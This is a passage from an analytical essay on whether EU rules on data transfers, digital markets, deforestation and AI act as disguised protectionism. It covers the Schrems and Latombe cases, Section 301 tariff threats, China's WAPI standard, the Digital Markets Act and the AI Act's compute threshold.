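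The court upheld the standard contractual clauses. But a contract can't bind the NSA, so a company must check whether the receiving country's law lets the recipient keep its promises, and stop the transfer if it doesn't. This requirement affected far more businesses than the end of Privacy Shield did, since hundreds of thousands of companies used the clauses and thousands relied on Privacy Shield, according to O'Leary (2020), in *EU court rejects data transfer tool in Max Schrems case*.

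### The third deal and the Latombe case

In October 2022 President Biden issued an executive order that restricted intelligence agencies' use of foreigners' data. His administration also created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission accepted these changes in July 2023 and adopted the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Data Privacy Framework. He sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). Latombe argued that the review court depended on the American executive, and that agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or independent authority. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed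 his case in September 2025. It found that American protection had been adequate when the Commission adopted its decision, according to a notice from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC, 2025, *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework*).

Latombe appealed that October. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds, including the president's power to secretly update the permitted purposes of bulk collection. The United States is a party to the case.

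The American law behind the framework changed in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that American companies make under the framework. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the whole arrangement has collapsed. The EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection regulators, also wrote to the European Commission about the ruling. The IAPP opinion article *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* disputes the claim that the review court cannot survive without an independent FTC.

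American and European consumer groups also wrote to the Commission through their transatlantic association, TACD (2026), asking it to revoke its decision if it finds that American oversight is not independent enough. The American groups gain nothing if European cloud companies win customers, so their support is better evidence of a real privacy concern than a European competitor's would be.

EU and US officials still defended the framework in November 2026. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that an American official saw no practical effect on the FTC's work, while a Commission official said the ruling mainly concerned commercial privacy, not government access. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework. Latombe was waiting for the Court of Justice to rule, and Schrems's lawyers were drafting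 a new complaint.

### Whether the court's rulings show sincerity

Defenders of the EU can point out that the European Commission wanted these deals and the EU's top court struck them down anyway. If the privacy rules were disguised trade policy, the officials in charge of trade would presumably control them.

However, a protectionist court would also have struck down Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield, because the rulings raised American firms' costs. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the judges are protecting European companies, and expects 80% of protectionist courts and 60% of sincere ones to reject the deals. The rulings should then raise the observer's estimate only to 36%. They show that the judges are independent of the Commission, but they reveal little about the judges' motives.

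The Commission's conduct is more reassuring about its own motives. It could have helped European cloud firms by letting either deal lapse, but both times it negotiated a replacement. Passing up that chance is evidence against protectionism, although the Commission also had to consider the many European businesses that buy American services.

Cases in which no American firms stood to lose provide better evidence about the judges. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down the EU's own directive requiring telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. According to *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention plans* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026), Belgium lost two similar national laws after rulings in 2014 and 2020. European governments wanted these powers, and removing them did not help European cloud companies. If the observer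 expects such rulings from 80% of sincere courts but only 20% of protectionist ones, the estimated probability of protectionism falls from 36% to about 13%.

American critics reply that much European surveillance never reaches the Court of Justice, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The court can review a law that makes companies keep or hand over data, as Belgium's did, but generally not an intelligence agency's own tapping of a cable. It does consider such tapping when it judges the United States. The European Court of Human Rights can review European agencies, but its rulings don't stop data from moving between EU countries. A French company can send data to Hungary without studying Hungarian surveillance law, but needs a legal justification to send it to Oregon. Cordero argues that American law restricts official access to data more than the law of many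 EU states does.

This complaint is partly right. The difference has an innocent explanation, since it follows from how the member states divided power between themselves and the EU, but that doesn't make Europeans' data any safer from European agencies. In trade law terms, the regime is not fully even-handed, and its privacy aim doesn't fully explain why.

A pending case about Belgium's current data retention law, adopted in 2022, may provide a further test. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, concluded in September 2026 that EU law forbids several of its provisions. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let governments order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data if strict technical barriers stopped anyone from combining the different types. Berthélémy and Lund, who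 campaign for privacy, fear this would allow mass retention. If the judges give European governments this freedom and then refuse comparable freedom to the United States, the charge of double standards will be much stronger.

### The privacy exception in services law

Article XIV of the GATS lets a government restrict trade in services when necessary to secure compliance with certain laws, expressly including those that protect the privacy of personal data. Those laws must be consistent with the GATS, and the restriction must also satisfy the article's opening paragraph, known as the chapeau.

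An American complaint might start with adequacy decisions, which give some countries' firms easier access to European data than others get. The EU would invoke the privacy exception. The United States would then have to propose a less restrictive measure that protected Europeans equally well, such as holding the exporting company responsible for the data wherever it went. That might protect the data from careless companies but not from a government with a lawful order for it.

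The GDPR's data transfer rules have some of the features that saved the revised American shrimp rules. A country needs "essentially equivalent" protection, not a copy of the GDPR, and a company in a country without an adequacy decision can qualify through contracts. But a company can't promise that its government won't access the data, whereas a shrimp boat's crew can prove that they used the right net. The GDPR also requires the Commission to review each adequacy decision at least every four years and to withdraw it if protection declines. After the palm oil rulings, a late or careless review could itself be a legal weakness.

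No WTO panel has ruled on any of this, probably because the United States has had better options. The three deals and the contractual clauses kept most data moving, so American losses were never like those a ban would have caused. In a WTO case, the EU could have presented evidence about the NSA, and an American victory could have limited America's own restrictions on data. Since December 2019, either side could also have blocked a final result by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals. Washington could instead negotiate or apply other pressure, such as threatening tariffs over EU digital rules.

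### Trade clauses on data and source code

Newer trade agreements deal with data directly but differ in how much freedom they leave regulators. The EU's 2018 model clauses were meant for its future agreements. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) links countries around the Pacific and now includes the United Kingdom. The USMCA covers the United States, Mexico and Canada.

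| Clause | What it forbids | What regulators may still do |
|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses on data | Requiring companies to store or process data locally | Adopt whatever privacy safeguards the government "deems appropriate", including limits on transfers |
| CPTPP clauses on data | Blocking business transfers of data or requiring local storage | Restrict data for a legitimate public aim, if the restriction is not disguised protection and goes no further than required |
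| USMCA clause on source code | Requiring access to a program's source code as a condition of importing or selling it | Demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure |

A country that requires local storage, perhaps to help its own data centres, would break the EU's clauses. But the same clauses let the EU keep its transfer rules without proving that they are necessary. Because the government decides for itself what is appropriate, the clauses would protect both genuine privacy laws and disguised protectionism from a tribunal like the one that judged the hormone ban. The CPTPP keeps a necessity test, which gives exporters a better chance of showing that a privacy rule is a pretext but exposes genuine rules to more litigation.

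Source code is the text programmers write to make software work. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from demanding it as a condition of market access and passing it to local competitors. A clause like this could also stop an AI safety audit. If a country required its inspectors to read the training code of every advanced AI model before anyone could sell the model there, it would be making access to source code a condition of sale. The USMCA's exception would help a regulator investigating a particular model after an accident, but a routine check of every model might not count as a "specific" inspection.

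Inspectors can still learn a good deal about a model without seeing its code, by questioning it and studying its answers. The clause may not cover a model's weights at all, because they are billions of numbers acquired in training, not text that a programmer wrote. A government could also fall back on the agreement's general exceptions, but it would have to show that its measure was necessary, which few governments have managed at the WTO. Negotiators could avoid most of this uncertainty by stating that regulators may inspect code before a product goes on sale, provided they keep it confidential.

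The United States had promoted rules on data flows and source code for years. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for them in WTO talks on electronic commerce, saying it wanted room to debate its own regulation of technology.

### The accuser adopts its own restrictions

In April 2025 a US Justice Department rule took effect that limits transfers of Americans' sensitive data to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It applies to large collections, such as genetic data on more than 100 people, the locations of more than 1,000 devices, or health records of more than 10,000 people. Companies may not sell such data to buyers linked to those countries. They may still hire staff or suppliers with such links, provided the companies meet specified security requirements. Companies that sell the data to buyers in any other foreign country must require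 them to promise not to pass it on to a country of concern.

Unlike the GDPR, the American rule responds to officials' fear that hostile governments could use the data for spying or blackmail. It names particular countries instead of setting a standard that any country could meet, so China cannot leave the list by improving its privacy law. An American data broker can still sell most of the same information within the United States, which has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

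The rule nevertheless rests on the argument Schrems made in court, that data can become dangerous once a foreign government can access it. Having adopted the rule, the United States can hardly argue that concern about foreign surveillance is merely a cover for protectionism. It can still make what were always its better arguments, that EU rules cost too much or hold Americans to a higher standard than Europeans.

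### Why the regime spread, and what it cost

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes how the GDPR changed products sold outside Europe and shaped other countries' laws. A company that has already built a compliant product for the large European market may find it cheaper to sell that product everywhere than to maintain two versions. Governments may copy EU rules because they expect them to be well made, or because matching rules make trade with Europe easier. Adequacy decisions are another incentive. Japan, for example, accepted extra protections for European data and received one in 2019.

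The regime also applies its main privacy duties to European companies, and it offers more than one legal route for sending data abroad. When the court closed one of these routes in 2015 and again in 2020, companies could switch to contracts while officials negotiated. Without that flexibility, the rulings would probably have caused a much more serious trade dispute.

Researchers have measured some of the GDPR's economic harms, mostly for the law as a whole rather than its rules on data transfers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share relative to smaller suppliers. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it still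 counts against the view that the law effectively protected European firms from American ones. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused data, so the figures don't show how much the loss harmed users.

The cost of the transfer rules themselves is harder to isolate, because companies rarely stopped sending data. They paid for legal assessments and new contracts, and some moved storage to Europe. These fixed costs are a heavier burden for a small firm than for Meta, just as the roof rule's would be for a small car importer than for a large one. Businesses also have to plan for the possibility that the Court of Justice could annul the third deal, as it did the first two.

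## How governments press the charge outside the courtroom

Since December 2019, a government that loses a WTO case over a safety rule has been able to block the ruling by appealing. Exporting countries therefore make most of their accusations outside litigation, through committees, published lists of trade barriers, trade deals and tariff threats. These channels can be quicker, but they have no neutral judge, so the result depends more on how much the accused country needs the accuser's market.

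### Appeals that nobody can hear

The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal. The United States blocked the reappointment of one member in 2016 and later blocked all new appointments, under presidents of both parties. By mid-December 2019 only one member was left. American officials complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, treated its own earlier rulings as precedent and created obligations that governments had never accepted. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism but still wanted to fill the seats.

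A WTO panel's report takes effect almost automatically unless one side appeals. If one does, the WTO cannot adopt the report until the appeal is decided, which no longer happens, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". Indonesia did it in December 2022, after the EU won a case against the Indonesian ban on nickel ore exports. Losing governments don't always do this. For example, the EU accepted the panel's report in Malaysia's palm oil case.

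In 2020 the EU, China and a group of other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They promised to take appeals against one another to arbitrators and to accept the result. Japan and the United Kingdom joined later. The first award, in December 2022, mostly favoured the EU in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen chips. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement can't settle disputes over American safety rules or American complaints about other countries' rules.

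### Committees, lists and trade deals

The easiest way to make the charge is to raise a specific trade concern in the WTO's TBT Committee, which meets about three times a year and does not rule on who is right. If a country drafts a rule requiring imported kettles to pass a second safety test, an exporter's government can put the draft on the agenda, explain what the retest would cost and ask why the first test is not enough. The regulator then has to answer in front of other governments, some of which may join the complaint.

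Members now discuss well over a hundred concerns a year, many of which they have raised before. Henrik Horn, Petros Mavroidis and Erik Wijkström compared committee concerns with formal disputes in 2013 and found that few concerns ever became disputes. The committee may resolve most problems, or most complainants may give up. It is hard to tell which, because governments do not consistently report how concerns end. Governments later modified few of the draft measures in Lam's study, which suggests that big retreats are uncommon. But most drafts never attract a complaint, and a regulator can also respond to a complaint by explaining the rule or enforcing it more flexibly.

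The United States also publishes its accusations. Each year the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) issues the National Trade Estimate, a report on foreign trade barriers that draws heavily on submissions from American companies. A listing carries no penalty, but foreign governments can see from it what the United States may demand in the next negotiation. A listing is weak evidence that a rule is protectionist. The 2024 edition dropped a number of digital rules that had not changed since earlier editions listed them, because the Biden administration wanted to leave governments more room to regulate technology.

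Trade deals can turn such complaints into promises. In 2025 Indonesia agreed to accept vehicles that meet American federal safety standards, without requiring them to meet its own. If the country with the roof rule signed a similar clause, it would have to accept American cars with any roof that American law allowed. Manufacturers would avoid a redesign, but whether more people died would depend on how well American roofs performed, which trade negotiators may know little about.

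The EU's 2025 deal with the United States is vaguer. In it, the EU promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). American officials think this covers the EU's main technology laws, while the EU considers those laws justified. The European Parliament approved the deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026 without settling this disagreement (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*).

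### WAPI: a real security problem and a suspicious solution

In 2003 China adopted its own standard, WAPI, for encrypting wireless internet connections. It planned to require all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country to use the standard. It first set a deadline of December, then extended it to June 2004.

China could reasonably argue that the international standard did not protect its citizens. In 2001 researchers had shown how to break WEP, the encryption that Wi-Fi equipment then used. An eavesdropper who collected enough traffic could work out the key and read everything on the network.

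China disclosed WAPI's encryption method only to a small group of Chinese companies. A foreign chipmaker had to go through one of them, which could be a competitor, and might have to reveal technical details of its own products.

This requirement would probably have failed both of the main WTO tests. The need for better encryption does not explain why only Chinese firms could see the method. China also had less restrictive alternatives. It could have published the method, since good encryption stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the keys are secret. It could also have accepted the improved international standard, 802.11i, which engineers completed in June 2004. The secrecy may still have had an innocent explanation, because Chinese law already treated commercial encryption technology as a state secret, and an official could have applied that law without considering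 Intel's market share.

Intel said it would not meet the deadline and would stop selling the affected chips in China. In March 2004 the American secretaries of state and commerce and the US Trade Representative wrote jointly to Chinese leaders. At trade talks in Washington that April, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely and to work with international standards bodies, so the United States did not have to bring a WTO case.

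China published the encryption method in 2006 and proposed WAPI as an international standard, but national standards bodies voted for 802.11i instead. Chinese regulators later took a milder approach, approving Wi-Fi phones that supported both WAPI and the international standard. Foreign manufacturers still had to add WAPI support, but they no longer depended on a rival for the encryption method.

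American pressure therefore removed the most suspicious part of the rule. Chinese users probably lost little security, because a better alternative to WEP was about to arrive. The retreat doesn't show that China was insincere, since a government that cared only about security could also have accepted the new international standard.

### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 gives the accuser much more power. USTR can open an investigation on its own initiative. It must seek consultations with the foreign government, and it invites public comments and usually holds a hearing, according to RegFollower. If it finds that a practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, it can impose tariffs. A practice can be unreasonable under the statute without breaking any trade agreement, so a safety rule that would satisfy a WTO panel can still lead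 to tariffs.

USTR conducts the investigation and also represents the complaining country. DW says the process relies on the United States "internally demonstrating" that a practice is unfair. USTR's findings may still be correct, and its reports can contain useful evidence, but a third country should give a USTR finding less weight than the same finding from a panel.

A WTO panel ruled in September 2020 that American tariffs on Chinese goods, imposed after a Section 301 investigation, broke WTO rules. The United States appealed the following month, when the WTO could no longer hear appeals, and kept the tariffs.

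The threat of tariffs does not always work. USTR opened a case against France's tax on digital services on 16 July 2019 and announced its finding on 6 December, according to the timeline in USTR's *Section 301*. The United States prepared tariffs on French goods, then suspended them, and France kept its tax. In June 2026 President Trump was threatening 100% tariffs on French wine and champagne over the same tax. Canada gave way more easily, scrapping a similar tax in June 2025 hours before the first payments were due.

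The tariffs usually hit companies that had nothing to do with the original dispute. 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, quotes Yan Guangpu, a Chinese trade consultant, as saying that Section 301 typically opens a second battlefield instead of retaliating in the same field. French winemakers, for example, suffer losses over a tax on Google that they had no part in writing. Such losses give the accused government a reason to back down, but they don't show whether its rule is a good one.

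### The 2026 fight over EU digital rules

The main target in 2026 was the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that bars the largest online platforms, called gatekeepers, from favouring their own services, among other things. The Digital Services Act is closer to a safety rule because it deals with illegal content and other risks to users. American officials allege that both laws single out American companies.

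On 21 July, Reuters reported that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump to act against the EU's technology rules (Foo (2026), in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It said Google had favoured its own services in search results and restricted app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its app store. Google had 60 days to change both practices.

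Trump responded on 24 July by promising on social media to "immediately initiate a 301 investigation". He wanted the fines "entirely reversed" and expected a substantial tariff, according to *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026). He announced the likely penalty before USTR had investigated, which makes it harder to treat any later finding as independent.

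The strongest evidence for the American charge is the list of gatekeepers. Of the six parent companies named in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026), five are American and the other is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, calls the size thresholds "reverse-engineered" to capture American firms. There is some evidence for this in a 2021 statement by Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the law. He said the law should start with the biggest companies and not add a European one just to please President Biden.

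But a sincere competition regulator would also start with the biggest platforms, and most of those are American. The law also benefits some American companies, such as Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, which has fought for years against the fees and restrictions of Google's app store. The even-handedness test here is whether a smaller European platform could trap its customers just as effectively. If it could, regulators would need a better justification for the threshold than size.

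The charge that the EU is fining American companies to raise money is weaker. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that the EU's fines on Google add up to more than 2% of the EU's budget. But the July fine was only about 0.25% of the $403 billion annual revenue of Google's parent company. The DMA allows fines of up to 10%, so a government that mainly wanted the money could have asked for far more.

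Greer also argued that two other DMA measures against Google endangered users' privacy and security. Google said the law forced it to remove safety protections from its app store. Here the accuser made the safety argument, and that argument also served a commercial interest. European regulators face the same difficulty that foreign exporters usually do, because opening an app store can let in harmful apps, and Google also earns money by keeping it closed.

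The United States has also tied relief from its steel tariffs to changes in the EU's technology rules. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if the EU rolled back those rules (Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, refused. In October 2026 the Trump administration again warned that it would not lower steel tariffs unless the EU enforced the DMA less strictly, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

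Asking the EU for softer enforcement is clever because few outsiders would know if the Commission dropped an investigation or chose a smaller fine, whereas everyone would notice if the EU amended the law. In April 2026, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the EU "cannot give anything that concerns our legislation" (Euronews, 2026), but that promise did not clearly cover enforcement.

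By early December 2026 the digital investigation had produced no reported findings or tariffs. EU leaders were openly considering a digital tax of their own (Raw Story, *'Tide is turning'*, 2026), which suggests that the threats had not frightened them much. In *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) thinks European officials hardened their position mainly because of Trump's attempt to annex Greenland early that year. If so, the EU's resistance reflects its general distrust of Washington as much as its confidence in the DMA.

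The tariffs that USTR proposed in late November came from a different set of investigations, opened in March, into whether excess manufacturing capacity abroad was harming American industry. USTR found against 14 economies, including the EU, for reasons unrelated to digital rules. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) gives 5 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. USTR was also examining the EU's carbon charge on imports in another inquiry. With so many disputes open, even an EU concession on the DMA might not lower the US tariffs on its goods.

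### What pressure did to the EU's deforestation law

The EU's deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. A company may not sell these goods in the EU if they come from land deforested after 2020. It also has to record the coordinates of the land where they were produced. The same rules apply to European beef and timber.

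A large plantation with a digital map can provide the coordinates cheaply. But a chocolate maker may buy beans from thousands of small farms through several layers of traders, and some of those farmers have never had their land surveyed. Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and other exporters complained that the law ignored their own forest policies and would shut out smallholders. In 2024, three members of President Biden's cabinet asked for a delay, partly on behalf of American timber and paper producers.

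European opposition was also strong. Agriculture ministers from many EU countries wanted weaker duties for their own farmers and foresters, and German Chancellor Olaf Scholz asked for a delay. The changes that followed fall into three groups:

- **Delay.** In December 2024 the EU moved the start date for larger companies back by a year, to 30 December 2025. A year later it moved the date to 30 December 2026. Small companies got until mid-2027.
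- **Exemption.** The second amendment removed printed products such as books and newspapers.
- **Dilution.** Most companies further down the supply chain no longer have to file their own declarations. Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries can file one simple declaration instead of repeated ones.

Foreign and domestic groups asked for delay at the same time, so the effects of their pressure are hard to separate. Many of the simplifications, however, suited European foresters, retailers and printers, and all EU countries count as low-risk. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia do not, so their small farmers gained less, even though their governments had complained loudly for years. This suggests that domestic lobbying shaped the amendments more than foreign accusations did. The delays helped everyone, and pressure from either group might have been enough to obtain them.

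The Commission also gave a practical reason for the second delay, saying that its computer system might not cope with the number of declarations. That was probably true, but it offered politicians who disliked the law a convenient argument.

The United States did better than most exporters, though it did not win a complete exemption. In August 2025 the EU recognised that American production of the covered goods poses a "negligible risk" to the world's forests, and promised to address American producers' concerns. The low-risk rating may be correct, since American forests face less pressure from farming than the Amazon does. But a small country with equally safe forests would have found it harder to get such a promise written into a trade deal.

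In November 2024 the European Parliament voted for a change that would have strengthened the charge of protectionism, a new "no risk" category with hardly any duties. Many European producers, including foresters, would have escaped most of the law, while it still applied in full to their tropical competitors. Negotiators dropped the category the following month. A government can respond to complaints about cost by making a rule cheaper for everybody or by sparing its own voters, but the second option makes the rule less even-handed.

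Delaying a rule is a poor way to deal with needless costs, because it gives farmers more time to map their land without making the mapping cheaper. It also penalises companies that prepared on time. Several large chocolate makers, including Nestlé and Ferrero, opposed the second delay after spending money on tracing their cocoa. They may have cared about forests, but they also had an interest in making slower rivals bear the same cost.

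Domestic pressure has weakened other EU laws. The EU narrowed its rules on human rights and environmental standards in supply chains after European businesses complained. The United States then said the changes did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). Someone who saw only the American demands might wrongly conclude that Washington had forced the changes. American demands alone are also not enough to show that Washington caused the delays to the EU's AI Act.

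### When an accusation improves a rule

An accusation of protectionism is useful when a regulator can learn something about the rule from it. Suppose a kettle safety rule prevents burns worth $500 million a year and costs $300 million. An exporter's government shows that a duplicate test accounts for $100 million of the cost and prevents no burns. Dropping the test would raise the rule's net benefit from $200 million to $300 million.

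Now suppose that a powerful country threatens tariffs that would cost the regulator's country $600 million a year unless it abandons the rule completely. If officials think there is a 60% chance that the threat is serious, the expected cost of keeping the rule is $360 million. That exceeds the $300 million benefit, so they give up a rule that was worth having. Because the threat works through the size of the accuser's market, they would have done the same even if the rule had never had the flaw of a duplicate test.

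Threats can still help when a regulator would otherwise ignore a good argument. China might have kept WAPI's method secret for years if it had faced only polite questions in a committee. The pressure was useful because it targeted a specific defect that China could fix without leaving its wireless networks insecure. The American campaign against the DMA is less promising in this respect. ITIF's objection to the gatekeeper thresholds gives European officials something specific to assess. But Trump's demand that the EU reverse its fines, and his officials' offer of cheaper steel exports in return for weaker enforcement, don't help the EU judge whether those thresholds are fair.

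A poor cocoa-growing country may know exactly which part of a rule is needlessly expensive for small farmers, but have no tariff threat large enough to make a regulator listen. The regulator could correct for this by asking such countries for evidence early and publishing its reply to each proposed alternative. Otherwise it will tend to fix the flaws that powerful countries complain about, and may also drop some sound parts of the rule.

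## The EU AI Act as an alleged trade barrier

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the companies that sell advanced AI in Europe, most of which are American. American critics therefore call it protectionist, and China has complained about it at the WTO. The burden on American companies is real, but it mostly reflects their market share. The critics have a better case on technical standards, because the Act gives European officials some room to prefer European standards over international ones.

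### The provisions that draw the charge

The Act entered into force in August 2024, though its duties start in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and regulates "high-risk" uses in areas like hiring, policing and medical devices. It also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which companies can adapt to many tasks. Sekine, in *EU’s AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, describes the provisions that matter most to foreign companies:

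- The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. It can also reach systems used abroad if they affect people in the EU.
- Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.
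- The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. This is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of operations used to train a model.
- Model providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.
- High-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment before sale. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows certain European standards.
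- Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses, and €15 million or 3% for most other violations, including those by model providers.

Of these provisions, only the duty to appoint a representative explicitly treats foreign and European companies differently. Regulators can already reach a French developer at an address in the EU, so the duty mainly gives them the same access to foreign developers. Appointing a representative costs very little compared with training a large model.

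### Whether an AI model is a good or a service

AI built into a machine is traded as a good, while AI used over the internet looks more like a service. Sekine's example of a harder case is AI navigation software, which a driver can buy as a dedicated device or download as an app. WTO members have never agreed how to classify such products, and the answer affects what a complaining country could demand:

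| | If AI is a good (TBT Agreement) | If AI is a service (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment with domestic suppliers | Required for all products | Required only in sectors where the EU has accepted the duty |
| Necessity | The complainant can challenge any technical regulation as stricter than necessary | The question usually arises when the EU defends a breach, or in sectors where it has made commitments |
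| International standards | The EU must base its rules on them unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate | No equivalent duty |
| Draft rules | The EU must notify other governments and consider their comments | No general duty to notify drafts for comment |

The TBT Agreement would therefore give an exporter more grounds for a challenge. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2025), in *From Transparency to Standards*, reports the trade lawyer Marta Soprana's argument that the Act meets the Appellate Body's three conditions for a technical regulation: it applies to identifiable products, it lays down their characteristics, and compliance is mandatory.

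The second condition is the doubtful one, because many of the Act's duties concern how a company manages risk or selects data, and a buyer might not be able to detect any difference in the finished software. In a dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body said that a production method must have a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics. But the panel in Malaysia's palm oil case accepted that being "renewable" is a characteristic of a fuel, although examining the fuel would not reveal it. Da Fonseca Azevedo suggests that a panel could likewise treat an AI system's level of risk as a characteristic.

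The EU notified the draft Act to the TBT Committee in November 2021. This is some evidence that it accepts that the TBT Agreement applies, but governments sometimes notify a measure only out of caution or courtesy. Sekine notes that in trade law the EU has supported treating digital content as a service, even when the same content could be delivered on a disc. If the United States brought a case about a cloud-based model, the EU would have good reason to argue that only the GATS applied.

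Sekine thinks that keeping a non-compliant system off the market could breach the EU's market-access commitments under the GATS, in sectors where it has made them. The EU would then rely on the agreement's exceptions for public morals, health, safety and privacy. Sekine expects the EU's main difficulty to be proving that the restriction is necessary, but concludes that the Act could pass this test. The national security exception would probably help less, since its most relevant part applies only during a war or other emergency in international relations.

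Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) concentrates on the Act's bans and finds that they could conflict with both agreements. A single rule can fall under both. 고 (2026), in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, cites an older WTO ruling on magazines, which held that the obligations on goods and services can overlap. 고, a South Korean trade official writing in a personal capacity, points out that this could leave other governments commenting on only part of a regulation. If a hospital buys a scanner that sends its images to an AI model online, the EU might have to notify its rules for the scanner but not those for the online analysis.

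### China's complaint in the TBT Committee

China raised a specific trade concern about the draft Act in March 2022 and kept raising it through 2023. China initially made eight points, according to Lachmann's *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (2025). It wanted a narrower definition of AI and did not want regulators to have the power to demand source code. It later questioned the conformity assessments and the size of the fines.

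The EU replied that its definition followed the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and had to be broad enough to cover future technology. It also said that regulators would need to give reasons before seeing source code, and that the fines were modeled on the GDPR. Lachmann finds that the EU mostly explained the draft and showed little interest in changing it. China eventually dropped its request for a new definition, but the final one was still broad.

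The Act did change on one point that China had raised. The draft required the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". China argued that this was unrealistic for machine learning, and it was right, since nobody can check millions of documents or images for every error. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". But Siegmann and Anderljung had also called the original wording a heavy burden, and European developers would have had to meet the requirement too. Lachmann thinks that trade concerns about major EU laws contribute at most to secondary and technical amendments.

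Trade policy may have had more influence inside the Commission. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* reports that law professor Kristina Irion obtained internal documents showing that the Commission's trade department had asked for changes to the draft. The Commission restricted when authorities and outside auditors could see source code in order to comply with a digital trade agreement, which suggests that the safety inspections were not meant to hurt foreign firms.

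The complaint came from China even though Chinese companies had little to lose. Their chatbots receive about 0.03% of European chatbot traffic, compared with more than 95% for American ones. China also raised 14 of the 16 concerns about EU digital measures that Lachmann counted at the committee, where the EU has spent years criticising China's cybersecurity laws. China may have been responding to that criticism with its own, although its point about error-free data was a good one.

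### Who is above the compute threshold

The threshold of 10^25 operations decides which models carry the extra safety duties, so it is a good place to apply the discrimination test. For most large language models, a simple formula gives a fair estimate of training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the model uses at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Nemotron-4 340B, from the American chipmaker Nvidia, has 340 billion parameters and trained on 9 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion, or about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training.

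Most leading developers keep these numbers secret, so researchers must guess from other evidence. Epoch put the French developer Mistral's Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25, based on its training cost and the price of renting chips, and marked the figure as low-precision. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of two, the true number could be anywhere from 0.55 to 2.2 × 10^25, and the model might not be above the line. Estimates for American companies are also uncertain. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

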